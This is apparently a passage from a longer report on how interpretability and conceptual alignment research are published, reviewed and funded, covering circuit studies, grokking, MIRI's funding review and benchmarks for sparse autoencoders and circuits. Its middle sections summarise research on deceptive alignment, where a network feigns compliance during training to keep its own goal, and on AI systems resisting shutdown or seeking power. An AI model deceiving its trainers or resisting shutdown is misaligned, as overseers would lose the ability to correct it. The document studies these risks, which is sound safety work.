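A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough, a researcher who finds only one has a faithful but incomplete circuit. She can detect this by removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit will then fail while the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same groups of heads from both and measured the gap between the results. The gaps were small for random groups and for whole classes of heads. There were too many groups to test them all, so they also ran a search that added heads to a group one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap it found was 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's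 original logit difference.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing unnecessary. For each head, the researchers looked for a group of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

They also built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so someone using faithfulness alone would have preferred the less complete explanation. Completeness tests on random groups and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, while the search for the worst group found large gaps in both circuits.

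Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that their circuit fails the hardest tests, but the work was still publishable. The paper offered a new method, three tests that other researchers could apply, a comparison with a simpler explanation, and public code. Somebody else could write the next paper by passing a test that this circuit had failed. Other researchers have since devised harder tests for published circuits. Reviewers could value this work without believing that the circuit would help control a dangerous system.

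Wang and colleagues tried to use the circuit to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk, the model preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also left the model's ordinary neurons largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they switched off all the neurons after the first layer.

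Researchers still use the Mary and John task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives practical reasons for choosing it in 2026, including a one-word answer that is easy to score and existing studies to compare with. Each paper on a task makes the next one easier to write and review, which probably keeps familiar examples in use for longer than they deserve.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied an even simpler task and explained more completely how the network solved it. They trained a one-layer network on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113).

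Networks trained on such tasks often show a strange pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

They found that the trained network does addition by rotation. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It combines the angles for a and b using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. Finally, it scores each possible answer c by

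cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single value of k would not separate the answers well. If k were 1, the wrong answers 12 and 14 in the example would each score about 0.998. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the five scores, which all reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

The causal test was to remove parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the errors much larger. Removing everything except those five reduced the remaining error by 70 percent, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful noise.

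Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much the network relied on it at each stage of training. The network memorised the sums during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the rotation mechanism until pass 9,400, while its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy rose suddenly only afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. The researchers traced this to weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training and so favours the solution that needs smaller weights.

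A machine learning conference could value this result for its own sake. Other researchers had reported grokking a year earlier and were publishing competing explanations, so the paper answered a question its readers already had. Nanda and colleagues also connected the result to abrupt changes in large models. But they called their work only a proof of concept, because the analysis took a lot of manual work and their measures applied only to small networks doing this task.

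Other researchers wrote papers by changing one part of the study. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis from modular addition to a wider family of mathematical operations. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) examines how the solution forms during training, and reports that others had already worked out how networks add multi-digit numbers. It also reports that networks trained on modular addition may learn either a "Clock" algorithm, like the rotation above, or a different one that its discoverers named "Pizza". A careful study of one network therefore doesn't establish how networks in general do the task.

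Public money supported at least some of this work. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), another study of modular addition, acknowledges a graduate fellowship and a research institute's grant from the US National Science Foundation. This is weak evidence that the agency chose to fund the topic, since a graduate fellowship generally pays for a student rather than a particular project.

### How many papers there are

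Two studies have counted interpretability papers, using very different definitions. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) looked at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on language processing, which have had a separate category for interpretability and analysis since 2020. The number of accepted papers in that category rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, growing faster than in any other category that existed throughout the period. The category is broad and includes any paper that mainly aims at a deeper understanding of language models, whether or not the research examined a model's internals.

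Mosbach and colleagues then collected all the papers that cited, or were cited by, the conferences' papers from 2018 to 2023, 185,384 in all. A few famous papers can distort average citation counts, so they calculated the chance that a random paper from one category had more citations than a random paper from another. An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1 percent chance of having more citations than a machine translation paper from the same year. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. Most citations of interpretability papers came from researchers working on other topics, although the same was true of other categories. A program guessed the category of most papers from their titles and abstracts. When Mosbach and colleagues checked its guesses about interpretability, it was right 78 percent of the time on one set and 88 percent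 on another.

In a survey of 138 people in the field, 61 percent of whom did not work on interpretability, 133 considered the research important. Most thought that progress over the previous five years would have been possible without it, but slower. Respondents who did interpretability research, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

Outsiders, who include most grant officers, seem to hold interpretability in higher regard than its own practitioners do. This may be because insiders know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that insiders see the average paper, while outsiders read only the ones that became famous. The survey may not be representative, because people chose whether to answer and 41 percent of respondents were doctoral students.

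Citations exaggerate the effect in another way. Mosbach and colleagues found that interpretability research had strongly influenced 22 of the 50 most cited papers on other topics, while the other 28 cited interpretability papers mostly as background. Asked what the field lacked, a quarter of respondents said it needed a bigger picture or a more unified understanding. One wanted progress towards a higher-level understanding "instead of focusing on interesting individual behaviors", a focus much like that of the Mary and John study.

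Mosbach and colleagues left out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as well as blogs and forums, so they missed much of mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, covered those three conferences plus ACL and the computer vision conference CVPR. They counted 13 accepted main-track papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 count was 3.7 times the 2024 count, while the total number of papers at the five conferences grew by only 38 percent. The topic appeared at three of the five conferences.

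Khanbayov and Kurban assigned topics from titles and keywords, so they would have missed papers that described a circuit under another label. Their counts, like Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's, are probably well below the true number. Even so, 100 papers out of 19,800 is about one in 200. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but only 27 percent of the topics their method identified as rising in earlier data went on to triple.

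The growth in papers also came too late to explain the early funding. Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability proposals in 2021, four years before the surge in 2025. If publications influenced that funding, funders must have been responding to the few that existed then or expecting more to follow.

Acceptance rates would show whether interpretability papers have an easier time with reviewers. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, examined 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4 percent, ranging from 18.3 percent for papers on recognition to 46.0 percent for papers on radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs. Their text gives no rate for interpretability, and ICLR's own account of its 2026 review doesn't break results down by topic. Xu and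 colleagues tried the same analysis for NeurIPS, but authors there choose whether to make the reviews of their papers public, and almost all the public reviews were for accepted papers.

Xu and colleagues found that ten fast-growing topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5 percent in 2025, against 32.2 percent for the whole conference. In 2026 the gap narrowed, with rates of 32.5 and 28.5 percent. They could not tell whether reviewers favoured fashionable subjects or those subjects attracted better papers. Interpretability was growing fast enough that it may have had a similar advantage, but nobody has shown that it did.

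### Hand-picked tasks and toy models

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised this way of working in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts from 2023. He objected that researchers pick behaviours that are likely to have a neat explanation, show the examples that came out well, and treat the result as progress toward understanding large models. Toy models make the problem worse, because a researcher can often think of a short program that solves a very simple task, and so avoids the hardest part of reverse engineering, coming up with the right hypothesis about something unfamiliar. Casper wanted the field to judge its methods as engineers would, by whether they help people do useful things with real systems better than the alternatives do.

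Wang and colleagues partly support him, since they say they chose their task because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". They could not easily have published a paper saying that they had studied GPT-2 on a hundred behaviours and understood two. Conferences select for finished explanations, so readers see the behaviours that researchers explained but not how many they abandoned.

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They compared their circuit to the model organisms of biology, such as fruit flies, which biologists study closely because some of what they learn applies to other species. The backup heads are a good example of a finding that applies more widely. Anyone who tests a component's importance by switching it off now has to consider that other components may take over, whatever the model or task. But when Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium,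 the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affect the answer behaved differently, so at least part of the circuit may be specific to the small model.

The criticism that researchers already know the answer applies less to the grokking study. Addition modulo 113 is trivial for a person, but nobody had designed the network to do it by rotation, and the regular waves inside it surprised the researchers. Casper himself released two small networks trained on secret labelling rules and challenged interpretability researchers to work out the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions within a few months. The challenge tested the methods fairly, but only on toy networks.

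People also disagree about what counts as a toy model. Mosbach and colleagues cite the Mary and John study as an example of research that moved beyond toy models, because Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary text and not for their experiment. Researchers have since extracted features from commercial models such as Claude 3 Sonnet. This addresses the complaint about size but not the one about selection, because researchers still decide which features and prompts to present.

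Casper's demand for usefulness is the hardest to meet. He co-wrote a 2022 survey of interpretability that recommended testing explanations by putting them to use, and Wang and colleagues cited it when they designed their confusing sentences. But those sentences could have been written without knowing the circuit. If this is typical, a funder can infer from a conference acceptance that a team can produce a clear and checkable explanation, but very little about whether the explanation will make any system safer.

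### Influence without peer review

Some of the most influential interpretability research never went through a conference. Since 2021 Anthropic's interpretability team has published its main results on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The name recalls the "Circuits" thread in Distill, to which Olah had contributed. The first long article came out a few months after Distill stopped publishing, and described a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) as a series of components that read from and add to a shared running total, the "residual stream". *Toy Models of Superposition* and Anthropic's 2023 research on sparse autoencoders appeared on the same site. The team invited outside researchers to comment on some articles or repeat the experiments, and published their responses alongside.

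Peer-reviewed papers spread the influence of the Thread, which no conference had reviewed. Both ICLR papers depend on it. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their work "draws heavily" on the techniques in two of its articles. Wang and colleagues took their notation from one of those articles and their test for Induction Heads from the other. Mosbach and colleagues, who had excluded company blogs from their counts, still used "residual stream" as an example of how interpretability researchers change the way others talk about models.

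In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who were not at Anthropic, released a paper that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in small language models, and ICLR accepted it for 2024. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder study on the Thread in October 2023, and people noticed it without a conference. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, credits sparse autoencoders with making it possible to extract features from models with billions of parameters, and cites the ICLR paper alongside Anthropic's self-published work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The survey prints formally published sources in orange and all others in green. It asks readers to treat the green ones with caution but not to assume they are worse, because some have had thorough internal review.

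A well-known laboratory can get credit for other people's work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, describes the Mary and John circuit in detail and attributes it to Anthropic. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, identified that circuit. This is one mistake by one model, but people who know a field mainly by its most famous laboratory could easily make it too.

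Peer review probably matters most to researchers who depend on universities and government panels. Anthropic's staff already had salaries, an audience and colleagues who could check their work. Many people in the field have standing both in academia and at AI companies. Nanda was an independent researcher when he published the grokking study, but he had previously worked at Anthropic, helped write the first two major articles on the Thread, and said Olah's mentorship had made the study possible. He went on to lead an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, though it's unclear from his record how much the ICLR paper contributed to that.

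## Why conceptual alignment work was harder to publish and judge

A reviewer at a machine learning conference wants to know what a paper claims, what its results were compared with, which experiment supports the claim and whether the work is new. Wang and colleagues could answer all four questions for the Mary and John circuit, but conceptual researchers often can't, even when their work is careful and other people use it.

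### A paper without an experiment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered what happens if training produces a network with a goal of its own. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. A training program is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in reliably, because its designer did the searching. They called a trained network that does its own searching a mesa-optimizer, and its goal may differ from the one its programmers used in training.

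"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way until it met a blue door. The paper is particularly concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a network understands what training rewards and goes along with it only so that training will not change its goal. It argues that the network must care about what happens after the next update to its weights, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

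"Risks from Learned Optimization" consists mostly of definitions and two questions about when trained networks will be optimizers and what goals they will then have. Reviewers of an interpretability paper can check how much of a model's performance a circuit recovers, but here they could only agree or disagree that a distinction was worth making. The paper also had no rival method to outperform. The closest thing to a baseline was an older term for the same worry, "optimization daemons", which Hubinger and colleagues found misleading and hoped to replace.

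"Risks from Learned Optimization" reported no experiments. Its example of an agent trained in mazes with red doors was a thought experiment, and its main illustration was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors said in a footnote that they did not expect this analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Without measurements, they also had trouble weighing their own arguments. A deceptive network has to use computation to look for chances to defect, so training that favours fast networks should discourage deception. But such a network can work out parts of the training objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it, so training that favours compact networks might encourage deception. They did not know which effect would be larger, and called the analysis speculative.

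The ideas in "Risks from Learned Optimization" were new to most machine learning researchers, but people who followed discussions of AI risk had already encountered similar ideas under the name "optimization daemons." Hubinger and colleagues thanked many of the best-known alignment researchers for comments on drafts, so a conference would have struggled to find a qualified reviewer who had not already been involved. A reviewer in 2019 also could not have known that experiments on some questions about deceptive AI would later become possible.

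### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that supported Hubinger and colleagues' research, had been through an unusually thorough review in 2016. MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main programme, "Agent Foundations", used mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner should think. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate because it fell outside any established academic field, and set up its own version of peer review.

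MIRI chose five of its best recent results for Open Philanthropy to review. Four concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. The fifth concerned computer systems that reason about their own reasoning. Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisors Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah to assess the work. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss it.

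The external reviewers answered much the same questions as conference reviewers do. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two outside reviews of a paper on predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer believed that nobody else had studied delays without an upper limit, but thought a competent graduate student could derive the results in a day or two. The other listed existing work on delayed feedback and said that some of it already covered unlimited delays. This reviewer also asked why the paper did not try a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records, and found gaps in the proof of the main theorem.

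Reviewers also criticized a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One asked why anyone should want the particular properties its algorithm guaranteed, and pointed out that the algorithm was impossibly slow. Another wanted natural examples in which it gave better probabilities than earlier methods.

The paper on self-reasoning systems, which had already appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, impressed its outside reviewer, who estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. But Open Philanthropy cared most about whether the problem would matter for real AI systems, and two of its advisors doubted that it would. One rated the paper about as promising for safety as other research he had seen, and the other rated it less promising than usual.

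Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and recommended $500,000 for one year.

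MIRI still received its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and credited MIRI with having drawn early attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. The grant officers expected that renewing support after two years would require a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, or good results of another kind.

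Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI after one year. It recommended $3.75 million over three years, largely because of a very positive review of "Logical Induction" (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That 2016 paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that improves as the reasoner has more time to think. MIRI had shown the result to Dewey and Christiano during the first review, before writing it up. The new reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It said it would not normally make such a grant on this basis alone, and on balance its advisors' views still left it sceptical. It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made other grants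 in the area. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists another MIRI grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

So a conceptual organisation got millions of dollars despite its lack of conference papers. But the funder put much more work into the decision than checking a publication list would have taken, and its change of mind depended heavily on the opinion of one person with a reputation in machine learning. It also objected that the research was too far from the systems people were building, and better papers alone would not have resolved that objection.

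### Turning an idea into a theorem

Some conceptual ideas did get into major conferences once researchers had expressed them mathematically. For example, people had argued informally about whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Some said it would only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself, while others replied that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. "Corrigibility", a 2015 workshop paper by Soares and colleagues at MIRI, was a first attempt to formalise the problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) then modelled it as a game between a robot and a human, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted the paper for 2017.

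The robot has a plan worth U to the human, but it does not know U exactly. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. The human allows the plan with probability π(U), which depends on how good the plan is for her. The advantage of asking is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs about U. The robot should ask if Δ is positive.

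In an invented example, a robot estimates a 70 percent chance that its plan will gain a human 10 points and a 30 percent chance that it will lose her 10. Acting without asking is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking her first is worth 7 if she always decides correctly, because she stops the plan whenever it would do harm. If she decides wrongly a quarter of the time, asking is worth 4.5, still more than acting without asking. If she is wrong 40 percent of the time, asking is worth only 3, so the robot does better by acting without asking.

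Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by asking a perfectly rational human about its plan, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the plan's value has reason to ask only if the human is perfectly rational. The researchers also showed that a designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful.

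Putting the argument into this form showed which assumptions its conclusion depended on. It also let other researchers change one assumption at a time, much as they did with the Mary and John circuit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem using a standard technique for games in which a player does not know all the rules. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human first communicate her preferences to the robot, and finds that when she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

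The model left out much of what had worried people. It included only one decision, and the human was the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. More importantly, the model assumed that the robot already wanted what was best for the human. Developers cannot assume this if training might produce something like a mesa-optimizer, and the theorem does not show how to build a robot with that goal.

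*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which NeurIPS accepted in 2021, formalised the claim that AI systems would tend to seek power under many different goals. It defines the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. The main theorems show that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals.

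This definition also allowed the researchers to find exceptions, which show that seeking power is not optimal by definition. In one small environment, moving north leads to a state with power 3/4 and moving northeast leads to one with power 2/3. North is still the best move with probability only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for northeast, because gaining power can be a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work, includes the same counterexample, which an informal essay would probably have missed. But the theorems describe agents that choose perfectly for a given goal, and trained networks generally do not, so applying the result to them requires a further argument.

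### Forums and peer review

The gap between conceptual work and conferences can be a reason to distrust either one. People who distrust the work point out that much of it appeared on forums, where readers were often the writers' friends or colleagues. Celia Ford suggested in Transformer, a publication about AI, that safety researchers had left behind academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but had perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One reader who ran a safety programme agreed that the community spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

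Others blame the conferences. Another reader replied that academics do only the most incremental and predictable work because grant committees shape them. A third said that most participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences, and that the rest work on topics that don't interest academics. These are readers' impressions, unsupported by data.

The Open Philanthropy Project's review of MIRI offers better evidence, and it supports both sides. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) wrote that MIRI deliberately chose problems that did not suit established methods and were "an awkward fit for academia". Before seeing the reviews, he predicted, largely correctly, that most outside reviewers would be lukewarm, partly because IJCAI's reviewers had already reacted that way to MIRI's work. He also explained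 that the paper on delayed answers contained an example in which the standard method fails, so at least one criticism seems to have missed the point.

But he had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of the commissioned experts found gaps in a proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. Someone on a forum might also have caught the gaps, but MIRI's own researchers had not.

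Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, gave a more radical defence, which Soares published with his reply. Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI safety mainly meant getting clearer about the problems, and that the most useful solutions would have very simple cores. He expected a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This may well be true of some good ideas, but it is also true of many trivial ones, and a funder who accepted the argument could not tell them apart without relying on someone she trusted.

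Some institutions have tried to narrow the gap. The "Concept & Feasibility" category at NeurIPS may give some conceptual papers a route to publication. According to a reader of Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute held a conference to involve more academics and could fund only half the projects it wanted to support from a £15 million grant programme. These efforts bring more academics into alignment research, but don't necessarily make it easier to judge arguments that nobody can test.

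### Safety papers since 2020

Conferences now accept much more safety research than they did in 2020. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) analysed 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent).

Work on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of the safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. The number of these papers grew from 19 to about 417, but other topics grew faster. These included red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave, and alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as intended. A student or funder who wanted publishable safety research in 2020 would have found a very small field that was mostly interpretability. By 2025 there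 were plenty of alternatives, so ease of publishing can explain less of any recent preference for interpretability.

Conceptual work did not share in this growth. Agent foundations had 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent as the conferences grew. Over these six years, 93.8 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which a paper like *Risks from Learned Optimization* could not have supplied.

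These figures depend on how safety is defined and on a language model's classification of the papers from their titles and abstracts. A second model agreed with the first on whether safety was a main concern for 85 percent of papers, which is only moderately better than chance. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller, published in 2026, counted robustness and all explainability research as safety, so it included many papers that Silva left out. Neither definition would add many conceptual papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the narrower count, 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, the danger that Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019.

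## Benchmarks and scores for interpretability methods

Most safety papers at the major conferences rely on automated scores, which conceptual researchers can rarely supply. Interpretability researchers can supply them, but it is hard to say what the scores should measure. Researchers can test a program that recognises dogs against photographs people have labelled, but they have no list of correct explanations of what happens inside a language model.

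*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's logic. The paper points out that people can't see this logic directly, and that a false but convincing explanation can make them trust a system too much. Researchers therefore measure something they can observe and hope it tracks faithfulness. They might check whether an explanation holds enough information to rebuild the model's activations, or whether the model behaves the same way when only the parts named in the explanation are working.

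### Scoring a sparse autoencoder

In the basic version of a sparse autoencoder, a training program adjusts the SAE to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x stands for the model's original activations, h for the SAE's list of feature values, and x̂ for the activations the SAE rebuilds from h. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the feature values times λ, a number the researchers choose. A larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features.

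Suppose a model has only two activations, 4 and 3, and the SAE has one feature for each. If the SAE uses only the first feature, with a value of 4, it rebuilds the activations as 4 and 0, with a squared error of 9. If it uses both features, with values of 4 and 2, it rebuilds them as 4 and 2, with a squared error of 1. Training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the feature values. When λ is 1, the totals are 13 for one feature and 7 for two, so training favours using both. When λ is 5, the totals are 29 and 31, so it favours using one.

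Researchers then report L0, the average number of features active at once. It is 1 or 2 in this example and usually between 20 and 200 for language models. Some newer designs penalise this count directly or fix it in advance.

Researchers also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next word. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the usual formula for the share of performance recovered:

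(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary prediction error, H* is its error with the rebuilt activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.2 and H₀ is 7.0, the SAE recovers 4.8 of the 5 points of error that the zeros add, or 96 percent. If H₀ were 12, the same SAE would score 98 percent. The error is on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of 0.2 means that the model's typical probability for the right word has dropped by about 18 percent, a larger drop than a score of 96 percent suggests.

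An SAE can usually rebuild activations better if more of its features are active at once, so researchers compare designs at the same L0, the average number of active features. For a while, the main evidence for most new designs was better reconstruction at a given L0. But an SAE can do well on both measures and explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could in theory rebuild activations perfectly with one active feature at a time, for example by keeping a separate feature for every possible pattern of activations.

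The sparsity penalty can also reward misleading features. If an SAE has separate features for "pig" and "mammal," both are active when a text mentions a pig. If the "mammal" feature instead responds to every mammal except pigs, only one feature is active and the penalty is lower. Researchers call this feature absorption. In Karvonen and colleagues' example, a feature for words that start with S might work for 95 percent of those words and fail, for no apparent reason, on the rest. Someone labeling the feature from the texts that activate it would see only words starting with S and miss the failures.

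### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually score a circuit much as Wang and colleagues did, by ablating everything outside it (replacing those outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from a different sentence) and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". N is the whole network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated.

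In an invented example, the whole network favours the right answer by 4 points, the circuit favours it by 3, and the network with everything ablated favours it by 2. The circuit accounts for one of the two points that ablation removes, so its faithfulness is 50 percent, not the 75 percent obtained by dividing 3 by 4.

A circuit's faithfulness can also exceed 100 percent. The Mary and John circuit includes heads that lower the score of the right name, and without them it would probably favour "Mary" more strongly. That might be welcome when the goal is to find the parts that help a model succeed, but it should count as an error when the goal is to explain everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rises with faithfulness and one that measures how far faithfulness is from 100 percent in either direction. Both combine results from circuits of ten sizes,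 from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, so that a method can't score well just because it was tested at a convenient size.

The result still depends on which sentence supplies the replacement outputs. If the researchers replace a name with a random one, for instance, they test whether the circuit makes "Mary" more likely than a random name, which is a different task from producing "Mary".

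### Tests with a known answer

Researchers lack a list of correct explanations, but they can study cases where people already know the answer. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues, used photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and textures. It took the area where a channel of an image network was most active and the area people had labelled as, say, a lamp, and divided their overlap by their combined area. If the two areas overlapped in 30 pixels and covered 100 altogether, the score was 0.3. The method scored every channel without anyone having to look at pictures for each one, but it could find only concepts that people had labelled.

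Researchers can test methods for finding circuits on networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, translates a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly which parts do what. The resulting networks are quite unlike those produced by ordinary training. InterpBench, from 2024, narrows the difference by training networks to implement circuits that researchers specified in advance. But Mueller and colleagues note that its tasks are relatively simple because people have to design the circuits by hand.

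Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a NeurIPS paper from 2024, used two Tracr circuits to check a set of statistical tests, which they also applied to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. Their strictest tests ask three things of a circuit:

- On any given example, the circuit should be as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it.
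- After the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no relation to how the full model does.
- Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant one matters, the researchers added random connections to the circuit and took them out again.

The Tracr circuits behaved as they should. Of the four circuits from trained models, the induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed two of the tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed the test for unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues don't report that the Mary and John circuit passed any of the three. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant fault, which is more likely with a small set of examples, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

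Shi and colleagues also found that the published circuits did far better than random ones. They concluded that the circuits were real discoveries but a long way from the ideal. Removing a fifth of the connections from two of the circuits hardly affected how well they imitated the model. So a reviewer who accepted one of these papers because its circuit had a high faithfulness score was right that the researchers had found something, though they hadn't found the exact mechanism.

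### Three benchmarks in 2025

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing methods. Three appeared in early 2025, and they differ mainly in what they compare.

SAEBench compares SAEs with other SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 of them, in seven designs, on two small open models and applied eight measures. These include the reconstruction trade-off and tests of whether an SAE separates different ideas. In one test, researchers try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. In another, they take a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender, remove the features related to gender, and check whether the bias disappears.

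SAEs with better reconstruction didn't reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures at the usual L0. A researcher who looked only at the older trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected what was probably the best design. Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also kept several tests on which simpler methods beat SAEs.

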